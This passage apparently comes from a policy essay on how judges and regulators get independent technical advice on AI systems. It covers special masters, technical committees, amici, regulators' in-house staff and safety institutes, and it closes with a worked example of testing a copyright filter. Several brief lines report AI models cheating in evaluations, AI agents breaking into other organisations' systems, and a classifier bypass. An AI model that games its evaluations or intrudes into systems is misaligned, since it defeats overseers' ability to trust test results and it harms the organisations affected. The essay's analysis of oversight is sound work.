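The two sides disagree about who was biased. In Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*, the chapter's authors reply that both scientists and judges had reviewed it. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, argues that a lawyer with a stake in climate lawsuits had a hidden influence on the text. He says that more than 40 per cent of the sections on extreme weather came from an article whose lead author also works with a law firm suing fossil fuel companies. Whoever is right, a handbook loses much of its value once judges suspect that politicians or litigants shaped it. AI companies and the copyright owners who sue them both have the money to try to influence such a handbook.

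### Advisers the court appoints

A federal judge who doubts both sides' experts can appoint a neutral one under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The parties may suggest names, question the expert before trial and cross-examine the expert in court. In most civil cases they share the cost in proportions the judge sets. When Oracle sued Google over its use of Java software, Judge William Alsup appointed an economist, James Kearl, to give an independent estimate of the damages.

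Judges seldom appoint neutral experts. A Federal Judicial Center survey, reported in an older edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, found that much of their unease about doing so came from the American court system, where judges expect the parties to present the evidence and a neutral expert doesn't fit easily. A jury may also give too much weight to a witness the judge has chosen. *The Neutral Voice* (Bolmer, 2026) discusses how such experts can help in complex cases where the parties' methods conflict, as they do in most disputes about how well a filter works.

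A judge can also use a technical adviser, who explains the technology without testifying. In the Napster case, a computer expert, A. J. Nichols, helped Judge Patel monitor whether the company was obeying her order to block songs. Napster complained that she had handed him part of her job, but the appeal court disagreed because Nichols had never issued findings of his own. The arrangement suited the filtering order well because the filter changed several times and the judge needed someone to explain each version.

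A special master has more power. Under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can ask a master to manage part of a case, hold hearings and recommend findings, usually at the parties' expense. The judge must first consider whether that expense is fair, and must decide any objections to the findings afresh unless the parties agree otherwise. Some masters know the technology well. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Grossman, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), is a research professor of computer science and serves as a special master in state and federal courts.

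A judge can delegate too much, however. In December 1997, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig as special master in a dispute between the US government and Microsoft. Microsoft accused Lessig of bias over an email in which he had joked about selling his soul by installing its web browser. The appeal court ended the appointment in June 1998 because Jackson had given Lessig the central question of the case, not because of the alleged bias. A master could therefore test whether an image generator still produces Ultraman, but the judge should decide whether the pictures break the law.

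### Committees that stay for years

One report from an expert isn't much help with an order that lasts for years, because the company will keep changing its product. The 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft created a committee of three software experts to help enforce it. Microsoft chose one member, the government side chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee, gave it an office at company headquarters and let it read the source code.

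The committee could investigate complaints and suggest solutions, but nobody could use its findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. This made it easier for Microsoft's engineers to speak openly, but the government had to gather its own proof if Microsoft refused to fix something. The committee was most useful on the technical documents that Microsoft had to give competitors. The documents contained so many errors that the court extended parts of the judgment, which expired in 2011.

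Judge Amit Mehta used the same idea in 2025, after finding that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Google must share some of its search data with competitors, and a technical committee advises on matters such as how to protect users' privacy when the data is shared. Committee members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. They may not work for Google or a competitor in the six months before they serve or the year afterwards.

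A committee like this could run the regression tests on Anthropic's lyrics guardrails. But a standing committee is expensive, and members who spend years with one company's engineers may start to see problems as those engineers do. It makes sense for a large company under a long order, but a single expert with a week to test the system would be more realistic for a small website like the one in Guangzhou.

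### Friends of the court, investigators and expert judges

A friend of the court, or *amicus curiae*, gives a court information or arguments without being a party to the case. In the United States, most volunteer, and many openly support one side. They cost the court nothing and can respond within weeks. The Supreme Court requires them to disclose whether a party helped write or pay for their brief, but trade associations that a company helps fund can still take part.

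The Delhi High Court appointed its own advisers after the news agency ANI sued OpenAI there in November 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. The judge chose two friends of the court, the law professor Arul George Scaria and the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan. Ramanujan argued that copying the articles for training infringed ANI's copyright, while Scaria was more willing to treat it as lawful. A judge can learn a lot from such a disagreement, because neither adviser was working for a party. But both are lawyers, so they were better placed to explain copyright than to measure how much text a model had memorised. Indian judges can send a scientific question like that to a commissioner to investigate and report back.

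Chinese courts that hear technical intellectual-property cases can use technical investigators, under 2019 rules from the Supreme People's Court. Some are court employees, and others come from patent offices, universities or companies. An investigator can inspect evidence, question the parties at the hearing and attend the judges' private discussion, but has no vote. The advice is quick, and the parties don't pay for it. The main drawback is that the court doesn't normally disclose the investigator's written opinion, so the parties may never learn about a mistake in it. The rules were also written with patents, software and trade secrets in mind, so a dispute over cartoon pictures may not seem technical enough to qualify.

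Some courts go further and put experts on the bench. The Unified Patent Court, which has heard patent cases for many EU countries since June 2023, has technically qualified judges who vote alongside the legally trained judges. English courts can appoint assessors, who advise the judge but don't vote. The Admiralty Court has long used experienced mariners as assessors to explain how a competent crew would have steered before a collision. Assessors and technical judges can spot a poor argument at once, but nobody can cross-examine them. Their knowledge may also be out of date. For example, an engineer who joined a court in 2015 may know little about language models.

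| Source of advice | Typical speed | Who usually pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's expert | Weeks or months | The party | The client chooses the expert |
| Court-appointed expert or master | Months | Both parties | The judge relies on one person |
| Technical committee | Slow to set up, then quick | The company under the order | Members grow close to the company |
| Friend of the court | Weeks | The friend, or whoever funds the brief | Hidden support for one side |
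| Chinese technical investigator | Days or weeks | The court | The parties can't see the advice |
| Expert judge or assessor | Immediate for a judge already on the case | Mostly the state | Out-of-date knowledge |

For an urgent order, a judge could combine two of these options. An adviser might spend a few days checking the company's claims before the judge issues a temporary order, and a committee or a fuller expert report could follow if the order is to last.

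### Advice for regulators

Regulators have an advantage over judges because they can build up knowledge between cases. The simplest way is to employ engineers. The US Federal Trade Commission has had a chief technologist since 2010 and opened an Office of Technology in 2023. The French data protection authority set up a five-person AI department the same year. In-house staff can answer a question the same day, and they work only for the regulator. But AI companies pay engineers far more than regulators do, and a team of five can't examine every model.

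Political changes can also weaken in-house expertise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the US government is cutting its expert staff while its agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The case concerned Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the FTC commissioner who had argued for deleting models. An agency's engineers may still give honest advice, but the agency heads who act on it now have less protection from dismissal.

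American judges have also become less willing to leave hard questions to agencies. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during a technical case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Since 2024, federal judges have had to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's tests, but they may have to decide, for example, whether a safeguard is "adequate" under a law. Caputo suggests that AI could help judges search long technical records and find the assumptions that matter. This could save a lot of time, but judges should hesitate to use a chatbot in a case against the company that made it.

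The EU has created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts under the AI Act. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, poses a concrete risk across the EU. National regulators can also ask its members for help, possibly for a fee. Perez notes that the panel cannot force a company to give access to its model. The Commission has to request access, and the experts can evaluate the model only if the Commission appoints them. The panel may therefore have to send an alert before it can test its suspicion.

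Europe's data protection regulators share a pool of outside experts, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) runs to help national authorities that lack a particular skill. One of these experts, Kris Shrishak, wrote a report at the request of Germany's federal regulator on how companies can respect people's rights over data in AI models, including through unlearning. The EDPB published it in January 2025. Such reports suit general questions that many regulators share, but they take months, so they are less useful when a regulator needs to know within days whether a filter works.

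Several governments have also set up institutes that test advanced models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations. These institutes have skilled staff and often see models before the public does, which few other advisers can match. But the American agreements are voluntary, so the center may lose access to a company's models if it upsets that company. The institutes also concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot copies song lyrics will probably need a different adviser.

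The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how little the public may learn from government testing. Perez reports that the government validated Anthropic's new classifier before access was restored. But the government had never disclosed a specific national-security finding, so outsiders could not judge whether the original bypass justified the suspension.

### Two proposals that would give judges harder questions

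Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 28 September, he asked for a temporary injunction that would stop the company from developing new models without independent guardrails. According to Stan, the injunction would also bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems as evidence of danger.

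Uthmeier argues that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, have publicly endorsed such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Even if OpenAI wants limits, a judge would still have to define them. The court in Highlands County would need to know which guardrails reduce the risk of another break-in, and who is independent enough to supply or approve them. It would also have to decide whether a fine-tuned version of an old model counts as new. The court can't settle those questions from the listed incidents, though they may show that something went wrong.

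In a letter of 15 October to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic proposed a more detailed procedure for California, in which independent evaluators would report serious risks to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, a court could pause the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, adds that companies would pay into a state-run fund that would pay outside safety auditors. Five days later, OpenAI issued recommendations that supported auditors inside companies but not court orders to block models.

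The Californian proposal has one clear advantage over Florida's motion, which is that a judge would start with a report from somebody who had examined the model. The fund would also keep auditors from depending directly on the company for payment. But the company would surely bring its own experts to court, and they would know the model better than the evaluators did. The judge might have only days to decide between them. A state that adopts this plan should therefore also give its courts a list of advisers who are ready to start at once. Both companies would be subject to the resulting law, which is a reason to read their recommendations with some care.

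### Whose knowledge counts?

Perez calls this question "epistemic standing". It covers who can raise the alarm about a system, whose evidence can confirm the danger, and who can challenge that evidence. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about these questions in June 2026. Anthropic knew far more about its model, but it was also losing customers every day the model stayed offline.

Under almost all the AI laws Perez studied, the authorities depend on information from the company they are regulating. Developers design the tests, interpret the results and influence how much outsiders can see. Companies in other industries also know their own products best, but those industries have built ways to check the companies' claims. Airlines, for example, employ engineers who can question the aircraft manufacturer, and an independent body investigates crashes. By contrast, a hospital that uses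 an AI system usually can't inspect the model.

The hospital does know how the system behaves with real patients, which the developer may not. Perez would give that knowledge more weight in three ways. The hospital could see how the developer had tested the system. It would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer at the same time, whereas EU law now requires it to inform the developer first. And if it produced credible evidence of danger, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The same approach would help with ordinary safeguards. Fans found the gaps in Napster's filter, and a court could let users report gaps in an image filter.

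The law can also limit how good expert evidence is used. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which up to five approved organisations can check whether AI models meet safety standards. Perez points out that people can use the results in certain private lawsuits over injuries or damage to property, but the state can't use them to enforce its own laws.

Finding independent experts may be harder than giving them rights. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Many who stay in universities also have ties to companies. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, at four leading universities, more than half of the computer scientists whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Copyright owners also employ experts.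 For example, most of the researchers who tested 14 image generators in 2026 work for Sony AI.

A court that rejected every adviser with ties to an AI company would lose many of the people who understand current models. It makes more sense to consider whether a conflict is too serious for the particular job. Somebody who owns shares in the defendant should not advise on an order against it, but a professor who once received a research grant from the company might still do so if both sides know about the grant. A less obvious conflict arises when a researcher depends on free access to a company's models and may avoid criticising the company to keep it. In an important case, a judge could appoint two advisers with opposing ties and ask them to write down what they agree on, which is probably safe to rely on.

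### Questions to answer before signing an order

An adviser can prevent the most common mistakes within weeks. Suppose a publisher owns Bramble, a hedgehog detective in a yellow raincoat, and an image service has been producing pictures of him. The publisher asks a judge to order the service to block the word "Bramble". The judge gives a neutral adviser two weeks and access to the service's records. The answers below are invented, but an adviser could get real ones in that time.

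| Question | The adviser's answer |
|---|---|
| What has to stop? | Recognisable pictures of Bramble, whatever the user types |
| What can the company change? | It rents the model, so it can check requests and pictures but can't retrain |
| How does the filter do against ordinary users? | It stops every request that contains the name, but none that describes the hedgehog instead |
| Which lawful requests does it block? | Those for blackberry bushes, which made up three-quarters of past requests with "bramble" |
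| Is there a better measure? | A classifier that checks each finished picture, ready in three weeks |
| When will this advice be out of date? | When the company switches to another model |
| What is still unknown? | How many users will try again after a refusal |
| Does the adviser have any conflicts? | A research grant from the model's developer, which ended four years ago |

The unknown in that table could change the decision, so the adviser should show the judge how much it matters. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people who want a picture of Bramble, 900 type his name and 100 describe him. In the adviser's tests, the service produces a picture of him 80 per cent of the time when given his name and 50 per cent of the time when given a description. Without a filter, it would make 770 pictures of him. With the filter, it would make only the 50 that come from descriptions, a drop of 94 per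 cent.

But if half of the 900 refused users then tried a description, they would get another 225 pictures. The total would be 275, and the drop would shrink to 64 per cent. If all of them did, the drop would be only 35 per cent. The company can find out which figure is closest by running the filter for a week and counting how many refused users send a second request.

The judge could then order the name filter for three weeks, because it is quick and stops some of the copying, and the picture classifier after that. Once the classifier works, the company could drop the name filter, and people could ask for blackberry bushes again. Before the switch, the adviser should test the classifier on other hedgehogs in raincoats, since the publisher doesn't own those.
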